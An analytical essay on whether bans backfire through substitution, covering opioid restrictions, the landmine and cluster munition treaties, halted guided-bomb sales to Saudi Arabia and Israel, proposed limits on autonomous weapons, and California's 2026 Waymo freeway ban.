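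Suppose a restriction stops 10,000 people misusing pills. At a yearly death rate of 0.15%, 15 of them would have died each year without it. If 6,000 of them move to heroin, about 30 die each year. For every 1,000 of those 6,000 who take buprenorphine instead, yearly deaths fall by about 3.6, so treatment would have to reach roughly 70% of them to bring deaths back down to 15. If the original pill users were in more danger than average, as seems likely, treatment could offset the added deaths while reaching fewer people.

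Congress abolished the waiver at the end of 2022. More doctors began prescribing buprenorphine, but the number of patients hardly rose in the first year. Some pharmacies didn't stock the drug, and many people who needed it weren't seeing a doctor.

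## The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions

Critics of class-wide drug bans object that a broad ban can include harmless compounds. Military officials, mostly American, have made a similar objection to the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), which each ban a whole class of weapon. Both weapons can kill long after a war, because mines stay in the ground and some of the small bombs that a cluster munition scatters fail to explode. Manufacturers have designed versions meant to destroy themselves. The treaties could have made war more dangerous for civilians if they removed those versions while the older ones stayed in use.

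### Two rules for landmines

In 1996 governments tightened a United Nations treaty so that it limited anti-personnel mines more strictly without banning them. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery now had to self-destruct. At most 10% could remain after 30 days, and a backup feature had to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. Armies could still lay long-lived mines by hand, but only in marked and fenced areas that soldiers watched.

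The Ottawa Convention went much further. It bans every mine that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact, however long the mine stays live. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their minefields within ten.

The United States refused to sign the landmine treaty. American officials argued that long-lived mines caused nearly all the suffering, whereas their own scattered mines self-destructed within hours or days. They also thought the treaty was unfair because it allowed anti-vehicle mines with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, but not the short-lived anti-personnel mines that American forces scattered among their anti-tank mines to prevent tampering.

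The break-even test gives reason to take this objection seriously. Suppose a long-lived mine stays dangerous for 20 years, or 7,300 days. Mines that just meet the 1996 limits stay live for about 46 days on average, counting the rare ones that never switch off. If harm is proportional to the time a mine is live, the break-even share is 46 ÷ 7,300, or about 0.006. A ban on only short-lived mines would therefore backfire if armies replaced more than about one in 160 of them with long-lived mines.

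Supporters of the ban replied that self-destruct features fail. After the 1991 Gulf War, a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait found almost 2,000 American mines that had failed to self-destruct. US forces had scattered about 118,000 in the war, so at least 1.7% had failed, far more than the Pentagon's tests had suggested. Many of the failed mines were probably harmless because their batteries had died, but clearance teams still had to treat each one as live. Even if all of them had stayed live for 20 years, the break-even share would rise only to about 0.02. The failures weaken the claim that these mines are safe, but they hardly affect the comparison with long-lived mines.

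The Ottawa Convention bans both self-destructing and long-lived anti-personnel mines, so its members can't legally switch from one to the other. A total ban is also easier to enforce, because any anti-personnel mine in a member's arsenal, beyond a few for training, is a violation, and nobody has to test whether it self-destructs. An exemption for expensive self-destructing mines would also have made it harder to persuade poorer countries to give up cheap ones.

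The American objection is stronger if the strict rule kept out countries that would have accepted a looser one. Russia, China, India and Pakistan rejected the Ottawa Convention but accepted the 1996 rules. Russia has still mined Ukraine extensively, so wider membership of a looser treaty doesn't necessarily mean more restraint.

### What armies used instead

Armies that gave up anti-personnel mines relied on several permitted weapons instead. Many kept directional charges such as the Claymore, which sprays steel balls when a soldier fires it. They also kept anti-vehicle mines and used more artillery and sensors to cover ground that mines had protected. Finland, which joined the mine ban treaty in 2012, destroyed about a million mines and bought other weapons to replace them. The United States developed Spider, a networked system in which a sensor alerts a soldier, who decides whether to set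 off the charge.

Most of these substitutes are probably less dangerous to civilians, because a person chooses when to fire. Anti-vehicle mines are an exception, since they can lie under a road for decades and then destroy a bus. Nobody has measured how much armies switched to each weapon, and few treaty members have fought a major war since joining.

Armed groups, unlike states, can't join the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that armed groups in 12 countries newly used anti-personnel mines in the latest reporting period. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that improvised mines are becoming more common. The ban may have contributed by making factory-made mines harder to buy. But improvised mines are cheap and take little skill to make, so many groups would probably have made them anyway.

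### The exemption for sensor-guided weapons

A cluster munition opens in mid-air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller bombs, called submunitions or bomblets. Those that fail to explode are called duds. In Laos, which the United States bombed heavily in the 1960s and 1970s, 9 million to 27 million duds remained after the war. They have killed or injured more than 10,000 civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024).

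The 2008 convention bans cluster munitions but exempts some weapons that are unlikely to cause the same harm. To qualify, a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms and can detect and attack a single target. Each must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a feature that disables it if the mechanism fails. The German SMArt 155 and French-Swedish Bonus artillery shells qualify. Each carries two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles as they fall.

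The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon used the same idea on a larger scale. It was an air-dropped bomb that released 40 submunitions. Each scanned the ground with infrared and laser sensors and fired a slug of metal into any vehicle it found. Any that found no target were supposed to blow themselves up, and a backup was supposed to disable those that reached the ground. The Pentagon said that fewer than 1% would be left as duds, but 40 submunitions was well over the convention's limit.

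The treaty therefore banned this more carefully designed weapon along with the crude ones, though it may not have worked as well as advertised. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen 2016) reported that Saudi Arabia used it in Yemen in 2015, and that Human Rights Watch researchers found several submunitions there that had failed to separate or explode.

### Stigma or falling orders?

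The manufacturer, Textron, announced in August 2016 that it would stop making the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2016) credited years of campaigning and called the treaty's existence crucial. Textron's spokesman cited reduced orders, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). Textron gave both reasons in its filing to financial regulators, adding that the political environment had made it hard to get approval for sales.

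The timing suggests that orders fell first. The US government last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, the year before countries adopted the convention. After that, Textron depended on exports. Abramson and Jensen list announced deals with India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, none of which has joined the convention. The treaty therefore didn't stop Textron's customers from buying, although it closed off most of Western Europe.

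Political pressure then threatened the remaining business. In May 2016, after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen, the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. A proposal in the House of Representatives to make the suspension firmer failed by only 204 votes to 216. Stigma probably helped end production, but it might not have if the US Air Force had still been buying cluster munitions.

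The stigma later reached a company that tested old stocks. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions* (2021) welcomed Northrop Grumman's decision to leave a contract to test the shelf life of stored cluster munitions. But the company's withdrawal didn't remove any of the weapons, and it's hard to see how testing them less would protect civilians.

### The 1% rule

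In June 2008, three weeks after countries adopted the convention, the Pentagon issued its own policy. After 2018, American forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, with no exceptions. Until then, they could use older ones with a senior commander's approval. This temporary grandfathering gave the Pentagon ten years to find replacements.

The Pentagon didn't buy enough replacements. In November 2017, a year before the deadline, it cancelled the absolute requirement and let commanders use the old weapons in extreme situations. It acknowledged in a memo that several years of budgets had "under-invested in replacement systems". The new policy required forces to keep the old weapons until they had enough better ones, with no deadline for replacing them. Newly purchased cluster munitions still had to meet the 1% standard or have advanced features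 to reduce the risk from duds.

Much of the old stock consisted of artillery shells. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine at least seven times from July 2023 to October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Estimates of how many duds these shells leave vary widely. The Pentagon's figure for the munitions it considered sending to Ukraine was below 2.35%, according to Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*. Military Times (2025) gives a rate of 2% to 14% for older American cluster munitions and 40% for Russian ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that clearance specialists have often reported 10% to 30% for American ones.

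These rates make a large difference for a shell such as the M864, which holds 72 bomblets:

| Shell and assumed dud rate | Duds per shell |
|---|---|
| M864 at 2.35% (Pentagon) | 1.7 |
| M864 at 14% (top of Military Times' range) | 10 |
| M864 at 30% (top of the clearance specialists' range) | 22 |
| XM1208, a planned replacement, at 1% | 0.09 |

The link between the campaign against the Sensor Fuzed Weapon and Ukraine's reliance on these older shells is weak. Ukraine needed artillery ammunition, and the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb designed for aircraft to drop on tanks, couldn't have replaced it. The Biden administration sent cluster shells mainly because the United States and its allies were running short of ordinary ones. An earlier investment in low-dud artillery shells might have filled that gap.

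The US Army now plans to buy such a shell, the XM1208. In September 2025 the Pentagon awarded a contract for it to Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The Intercept (2026) reported the deal's value as $210 million, while members of Congress Jacobs and Houlahan (2026) gave a ceiling of $829.1 million in a letter to the defence secretary. The shell carries nine submunitions and is meant for use against people and light vehicles. Nine is few enough for the convention's exemption, but the exemption also requires submunitions to pick out single targets, which these don't appear to do.

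If the XM1208 meets the 1% standard, it will leave at most about a twentieth as many duds as the M864. This is the best argument for regulating dud rates rather than banning all cluster munitions. But if the United States gives its old shells to an ally when the new ones arrive, the new shells will add to the total number of duds.

The US Air Force is replacing older area weapons with bombs that scatter metal fragments instead of explosive submunitions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These bombs leave no bomblets behind, so pressure over duds can also produce a substitute better than either of the original choices.

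### Would ordinary shells be worse?

American officials have also argued that armies without cluster munitions would fire massed artillery and rockets instead, and destroy more infrastructure. If five ordinary shells replaced one M864 cluster shell and 5% of them failed to explode, they would leave an average of 0.25 duds, compared with at least 1.7 from the M864, though each dud would be larger.

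The comparison is less clear for people near an attack. Five large explosions may do more damage to buildings than 72 small ones, but bomblets spread over a wider area and may hit more people in the open. This matters because most recorded victims are hurt during attacks. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of the annual Cluster Munition Monitor, counts 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025, 946 of them in attacks and 117 by duds.

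A single year's figures understate the harm from duds, because a bomblet fired in 2025 may kill someone decades later. Clearing duds can reduce that harm. American-funded clearance work in Laos helped cut yearly casualties from more than 300 to fewer than 50, according to a White House statement that Abramson and Jensen cite. Replacing cluster shells with ordinary ones probably reduces civilian harm overall, but nobody has measured the immediate effects well enough to be sure.

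### What the monitors' figures show

The latest casualty figures look bad for both treaties. The 2025 casualty total for cluster munitions is the second highest since the Monitor began counting, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). The Landmine Monitor, which also counts other unexploded weapons, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84% of these casualties.

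However, most of these casualties happened in countries that never joined. Ukraine, which hasn't joined the cluster munition convention, had 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties from mines and other explosives and Syria had 1,602, together about half the world total, and neither has joined the mine treaty. Syria's figure rose by more than 50% as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government, so it mostly reflects weapons that were already in the ground. The worldwide totals depend heavily on where wars break out and when refugees go home, so they are weak evidence of either treaty's effect.

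The record of members is better evidence. The Monitor has found no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any country after it joined the convention, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them in the latest period. All five are outside the convention, as are the 18 countries that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. The Monitor found signs of new production in nine of those 18, including Poland, Romania and Israel. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but production resumed under the American contract.

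The convention probably had less effect than this record suggests, because countries that expected to need cluster munitions had good reason not to join. The mine treaty faced a harder test, because Ukraine was a member when Russia invaded in 2022. The Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine, like Russia, has used anti-personnel mines.

### Destroying the old stock

The convention's most concrete achievement is that 42 members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. If armies had fired them all, a dud rate of 2% to 14% would have left 3.6 million to 25 million duds. The upper figure is close to the highest estimate for Laos. Many would have expired in storage instead, but some European stocks would probably have gone to Ukraine, as American ones did.

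Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty removes the old technology as well as blocking the new, whereas pollution rules for new power plants left old plants in use. Destroying weapons also makes a ban harder to reverse, since a government that changes its mind has to buy or build new ones.

Old stocks that remain can be transferred to other countries, as a US case shows. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to transfer to Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions held by Turkey, partly through a private company in Bulgaria, which is a member of the convention. If each munition holds 72 bomblets and 2.35% of the bomblets fail to explode, using them all would leave about 85,000 duds. The convention's members cleared and destroyed 64,898 in all of 2025.

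### The withdrawals

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition convention. It had no cluster munitions, but its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia shouldn't rule out a weapon that Russia uses. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the security situation in their region. Lebanon joined the mine treaty, so its total membership fell by four, from 166 countries to 162.

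Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty rather than withdrawing from it. The treaty doesn't allow suspension, and a member at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) called the suspension unlawful. Human Rights Watch (2025) urged governments to condemn both the withdrawals and attempts to suspend the treaty's central obligations.

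The departures give some support to the old American objection. A country that wanted only short-lived mines had to leave the treaty to have them. A treaty with an exemption for these mines might have kept some of the five, but it might also have attracted fewer members in the 1990s and left more mines in storage. It also isn't clear that these governments want only short-lived mines, since long-lived ones are cheaper and suit a border that an army expects to defend for years.

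Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Europe was again planning anti-personnel mines. All five countries are still bound by the 1996 rules, so any mines they scatter from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct. The countries may lay long-lived mines by hand if they fence, mark and guard the area, which is much easier in peacetime than on a front line.

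## Withheld guided bombs and the proposed ban on autonomous weapons

In December 2016, seven months after it suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, the Obama administration blocked the sale of about 16,000 kits that turn ordinary bombs into more accurate, guided ones. It did so because a Saudi-led coalition, at war with Yemen's Houthi rebels since March 2015, was killing too many civilians in airstrikes. An unnamed official blamed "systemic, endemic" problems in Saudi targeting, according to Defense News (2016), which put the value of the sale at $350 million. Henderson (2016), in *Saudi Arms Restrictions Reflect U.S. Exasperation Over Yemen War*, called the decision "apparently counterintuitive" because an air force that runs out of kits can still drop the bombs without them.

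Losing guidance makes a large difference to accuracy. Engineers measure a bomb's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the bombs land. If the errors follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance of landing within a distance *R* of the aim point is:

*p* = 1 − 2^(−(*R*/CEP)²)

Suppose a bomb has to land within 10 metres to destroy its target. With a CEP of 5 metres, roughly that of a satellite-guided bomb, 94% land close enough. With a CEP of 30 metres, which is good for an unguided bomb, only 7% do. A pilot would then need 13 or 14 bombs on average to destroy the target, and the ones that missed would land on whatever was nearby.

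### The wrong targets

The formula assumes that the crew is aiming at the right target. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the US research organisation CNA, had advised the coalition on civilian protection for the State Department and examined its mistakes with its investigators. *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance* (Lewis, 2019) describes two kinds of error from 2015 and 2016. In some strikes the coalition mistook civilians for fighters, and in others it hit a valid target but killed civilians nearby.

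Pilots and people on the ground had arranged most of the harmful strikes on the spot. The people on the ground usually lacked the training of American air controllers, and some pressed the pilot to strike quickly. Pilots couldn't view the list of protected sites, such as hospitals, in the cockpit. They had to call headquarters to check it, and they didn't always do so. In one case, the coalition could have avoided civilian casualties by waiting ten minutes for a vehicle to leave a populated area. Lewis found that some bombs did not perform as expected, but better guidance would not have fixed most of the problems behind these strikes.

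The Intercept (2018) describes a strike in which Saudi officers saw a family's tents on a drone feed. They had no other intelligence about the site, but an aircraft dropped a 500-pound guided bomb on it less than 50 minutes later. In August 2018 the coalition hit a school bus in a market and killed dozens of children, apparently with the same type of bomb. The coalition blamed the timing of the strike, but Lewis told PBS NewsHour that the problem was the choice of target. An unguided bomb might have missed the bus, but it could have killed other people in the crowded market.

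Poor targeting therefore changes the break-even share. Suppose a guided bomb kills ten civilians when the crew mistakes them for a target and one when the target is valid. An unguided bomb misses more often, so it kills six in the first case and three in the second. If each guided strike that goes ahead without a kit uses one unguided bomb, the results are:

| Share of strikes aimed at civilians by mistake | Deaths per guided strike (*h*) | Deaths per unguided strike (*H*) | Break-even share |
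|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 3.75 | 0.87 |
| 33% | 4 | 4 | 1 |

These death counts are invented, but they show why both sides could be right about different air forces. Withholding kits from a force that picks its targets well is likely to backfire. The worse a force's targeting, the more of its strikes have to continue with unguided bombs before a halt does any harm. (If pilots drop several unguided bombs to make up for the misses, the break-even share falls again.)

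### What happened in Yemen

The halt lasted about six months. On May 19, 2017, the Trump administration told Congress that it planned to allow the sale of about $510 million in guided munitions and related services, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *Senate Vote on Precision-Guided Munition Sale to Saudi Arabia*. The State Department argued that the weapons could improve Saudi targeting (BBC News' *Trumplomacy* (2017)). The Senate let the sale proceed by 53 votes to 47, as Stohl reported.

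American officials had hoped for the same improvement when they approved sales in 2015. Dafna Rand, a former State Department official, told a Senate committee in March 2017 that the improvement had not happened and that the issue was "target selection" (Abramson (2017), in *U.S. Eyes Resuming Saudi Arms Sales*).

Lewis counted the coalition's attacks and the civilians they harmed, using a public database of reports on the war. Dividing the deaths by the number of attacks gives the last column:

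| | Attacks | Share that harmed civilians | Civilians killed per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,980 | 8.2% | 37 |
| 2017 | 4,458 | 8.4% | 32 |
| 2018 | 3,838 | 14.6% | 36 |

Deaths per attack were slightly lower in 2017 than in the years before and after, and the share of attacks that harmed civilians rose sharply in 2018, after the US had lifted the halt. If the halt had made strikes less precise, attacks should have harmed civilians more in 2017 than in 2016 or 2018.

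This is only weak evidence against substitution. The halt blocked a future sale and left the coalition with the kits it already had. The blocked order contained roughly one kit for every airstrike the coalition carried out in the first four years of the war, so a six-month delay may not have caused a shortage. Fighting also moved between regions, and the data don't show which bombs the coalition dropped. WGBH (2016) reported that people in Yemen barely noticed the halt, and that on the day it was announced the US Air Force delivered four fighter jets designed to carry the same guided munitions.

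A longer halt might not have pushed the coalition to unguided bombs either. Britain, its other main supplier, was trying to sell it more weapons at the time, according to al-bab's *US-British rift over arms for Saudi Arabia* (2016). British guided bombs would have kept strikes about as accurate and cancelled any benefit of the halt. The Washington Institute warned that ending all American support might drive Saudi Arabia to Chinese and Russian suppliers, who would care less about civilian deaths. In another analysis, it noted that the coalition had used unguided bombs and cluster munitions from early in the war, even in cities. Finding unguided bombs in the rubble in 2017 would therefore not have shown by itself that the halt led the coalition to use them.

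Lewis found that American training and advice improved the coalition's conduct only when it used data on past strikes to address specific patterns of harm. Problematic strikes fell moderately from late 2015 to April 2016, while American advisers were helping the coalition study its errors. The improvement faded after a ceasefire and staff changes. The State Department then stopped most of this advice in September 2016, partly because it feared American complicity, and put off a Saudi request for more in early 2017. If the advice could have worked again, withholding it may have led to more deaths than withholding the kits did.

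### Large bombs for Israel

In May 2024 the Biden administration held back a shipment to Israel of 1,800 2,000-pound bombs and 1,700 500-pound bombs. Israel was preparing to attack Rafah, a crowded city in southern Gaza, and the administration was mainly worried about the size of the larger bombs. It released the 500-pound bombs in July, and President Trump released the 2,000-pound bombs in January 2025.

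The natural substitute was a smaller bomb, which would be an improvement unless Israel dropped many more of them. A 2,000-pound bomb holds roughly five times as much explosive as a 500-pound one. The radius of a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of the charge, and the area with the two-thirds power, so the larger bomb exposes about 5^(2/3), or 2.9, times as much area to that pressure. Replacing it with two 500-pound bombs would therefore reduce the total area exposed, while replacing it with four would increase it.

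Israel could also keep using the large bombs it already had. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the United States had sent at least 14,000 of them since October 2023, about eight times the number it was holding back. The hold probably served more as a warning than as a limit on what Israel could drop.

In December 2023 CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that 40% to 45% of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in two months in Gaza were unguided. An American official told CNN that Israeli pilots released the unguided bombs in a dive, which makes them more accurate. The estimate predates the hold by five months, when the United States was shipping Israel guidance kits, so it isn't evidence of what happens when guided weapons are restricted, though people sometimes cite it as a warning about doing so. It shows that a well-supplied air force may use unguided bombs anyway.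 We would need a similar estimate for the second half of 2024 to find out whether the hold changed the mix of guided and unguided munitions.

### What counts as autonomous

Unlike a guided bomb, which goes where a person aims it, an autonomous weapon picks its own target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the Geneva Conventions, defines such weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention once someone has switched them on. Sensors trigger the attack when they detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

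This definition covers some old and simple weapons. Landmines are autonomous, and so are the sensor-guided artillery shells that the cluster munition treaty exempts and the guns on many warships that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. But a drone is not autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN expert group's draft elements for an agreement, uses a similar definition. It covers systems that "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator carrying out those tasks.

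### The argument against a ban

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out the main humanitarian case for autonomous weapons in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Soldiers kill civilians partly because they are frightened, angry or tired, or see what they expect to see. A robot has none of these emotions and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure. It can also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot that sometimes made mistakes could still behave better than the soldiers it replaced.

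The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman used this possibility as an argument against a ban in 2013. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons may come to distinguish civilians from fighters better than people do, at least in some situations.
2. Militaries would then use them in place of less discriminating weapons.
3. A ban would stop law-abiding militaries from developing these weapons.
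4. Those militaries would go on fighting with the cruder weapons, and more civilians would die.

They also argued that autonomy increases in small steps, so treaty drafters would struggle to define where the ban begins, and that less scrupulous governments would ignore it. They preferred to develop standards gradually under the existing laws of war. Arkin was more cautious and supported a moratorium until the machines had been shown to perform well enough.

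### Would the machines be more accurate?

How hard it is to program an autonomous weapon to recognize a target depends on the target. A missile flying at a ship has a distinctive speed and direction, and no civilian object behaves like it. The ICRC notes that militaries today mostly use autonomous weapons against such targets, usually away from civilians and with a person able to intervene. An apartment that fighters use as a command post is much harder to profile. So is a person, because a farmer may carry a rifle and a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender.

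Some of the errors in Yemen look like ones that software could prevent. A machine can store the full list of protected sites and check it before every strike, and nobody on the ground can hurry it. But a computer could also show that list to a human pilot, which would keep most of the gain without an autonomous weapon. Arkin compares the machine with a frightened soldier, but not with a person who has better tools. A machine also wouldn't help when a commander sets it to attack the wrong kind of target.

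### Would they replace cruder weapons?

Suppose an autonomous strike does half as much harm to civilians as a conventional one. The break-even share is then 0.5, so a ban increases harm only if the army would replace more than half of its autonomous strikes with conventional ones. If it would replace all of them, the ban doubles the harm. But if autonomous weapons are cheap enough that the army carries out three strikes instead of one, the ban replaces three autonomous strikes with one conventional strike and reduces total harm by a third.

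Many critics of autonomous weapons expect this kind of growth. Human Rights Watch warned in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who study the law and ethics of robotics, object that Arkin's argument compares only individual strikes, when autonomous weapons might also start an arms race, make wars more frequent or escalate a crisis before anyone can intervene. These dangers are plausible but hard to measure. As with the risk of a reactor accident in the German case, even a small chance of a war between major powers could outweigh the good done by more careful strikes.

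Other objections don't depend on how many people die. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing that neither the commander nor the programmer intended or could foresee. The philosopher Peter Asaro and the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell argue that only a human being should decide to kill another. Someone who agrees can support a ban even if it increases deaths, but those deaths would be a serious harm, and supporters should acknowledge that. Anderson and Waxman answered that insisting on individual criminal blame could block machines that would save lives. The record in Yemen also makes it hard to assume that human decisions bring accountability, since the coalition sometimes blamed the victims in the published summaries of its investigations.

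### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has become the main test of AI guidance in combat. Small attack drones there often fail because jamming cuts the operator's video link near the end of the flight. With terminal guidance, the operator picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link drops.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Success rates without the software vary a lot, however. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that 43% of its flights hit the intended target, mostly without such software. If the software raised that unit's rate to 70–80%, the rate would less than double.

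These figures measure how often drones hit the targets their operators chose. A jammed drone often crashes in an empty field, so a higher hit rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm to civilians. The figures also support the critics' worry about growth. An army with 900 drones can hit about 100 targets if each takes nine drones, and at least 450 if each takes one or two. Neither side has cut drone production as drones have improved.

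Accurate drones can also make deliberate attacks on civilians easier. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian operators had used small drones to hunt civilians around the city of Kherson, and had killed almost 150 people. Accuracy and human control did not protect these victims, whom the operators could see on camera.

The definition of an autonomous weapon matters more to the argument against a ban than the hit rates do. A person still chooses the target in these systems, so the ICRC doesn't class them as autonomous weapons, and its proposed ban wouldn't cover them. Fully autonomous attacks are still rare. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) cites activists who say that drones have independently struck targets in a few cases, but not on a wide scale.

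In many situations, an army under the ban could therefore use the same drone, with the same guidance, and have a person pick the target, rather than go back to unguided shells. The main exception is when jamming cuts the link before the operator has found a target. Only a fully autonomous drone can then continue, and the alternative may well be artillery. Both armies in Ukraine have partly solved this problem with drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, but the fibre limits their range.

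### Banning some and regulating others

Most treaty proposals would now ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict, along with all autonomous weapons aimed at people. It would confine the others to certain types of target and to places without civilians, limit how long and how widely they operate, and require human supervision.

This approach avoids the worst substitutions. Navies could keep their automatic missile defences, since people react too slowly to replace them. Armies could keep sensor-guided anti-tank shells, at least away from civilians, rather than fire more ordinary ones. The ban would mainly cover weapons aimed at people, where machines are least likely to be accurate and an operator can often do the same job. It would still rule out some uses Arkin had in mind, such as robots that clear buildings, even if they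 turned out to be safer than soldiers. A treaty could allow for that with a scheduled review, but bans are difficult to change.

The UN group's draft of December 2025 is looser. It prohibits autonomous weapons that can't be used in compliance with the laws of war, which those laws already forbid. It says governments "should" take other precautions, such as keeping the weapons within a defined area and using them only against military objects. A rule this loose would cause little substitution because it would give militaries little reason to change what they use. A draft text that governments submitted to the CCW (2025) also follows the two-tier approach. The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the 1996 limits on landmines.

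### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The treaty works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Before its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on a set of rules, and a clear majority backed a plan to agree on a binding protocol by 2028.

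*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan became weaker in the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. Around 2 a.m. on November 21, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by 3:30. The final text commits countries to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that it leaves open whether the rules will be binding or optional.

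Supporters of a treaty may now pursue one outside the CCW, as campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions did. A majority could then agree on strict rules without Russian or American consent. But those rules would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and Russia, among the leading developers of these weapons, would probably stay out. Members that gave up autonomous weapons would have to consider what to use against an enemy that had kept them. The same problem led Finland, Poland and the Baltic states to leave the landmine treaty.

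## Restrictions on driverless cars

Driverless cars have a long driving record, whereas autonomous weapons have hardly any combat record to compare with that of soldiers. Police have also counted the crashes of human drivers, the main substitute for driverless cars, for decades. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American service of robotaxis (taxis with nobody at the wheel). Its cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare their rate of injury crashes per mile with that of human drivers.

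### California's freeway order

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. On November 5, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

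Waymo had begun public freeway rides only a year earlier, and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into work zones. It recalled the cars, updated their software and prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The update evidently didn't solve the problem, as a new recall in November covered 4,488 cars after Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times. Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the company had no final fix.

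The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued. The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards.

Other limits go further. New York State has long required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and Boston city councillors proposed in 2025 that every robotaxi carry a human safety operator. Such a rule allows the technology but removes the saving on wages, so few companies would offer the service. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

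### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. They were in 0.67 crashes that injured anyone per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. They were in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, which works out to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

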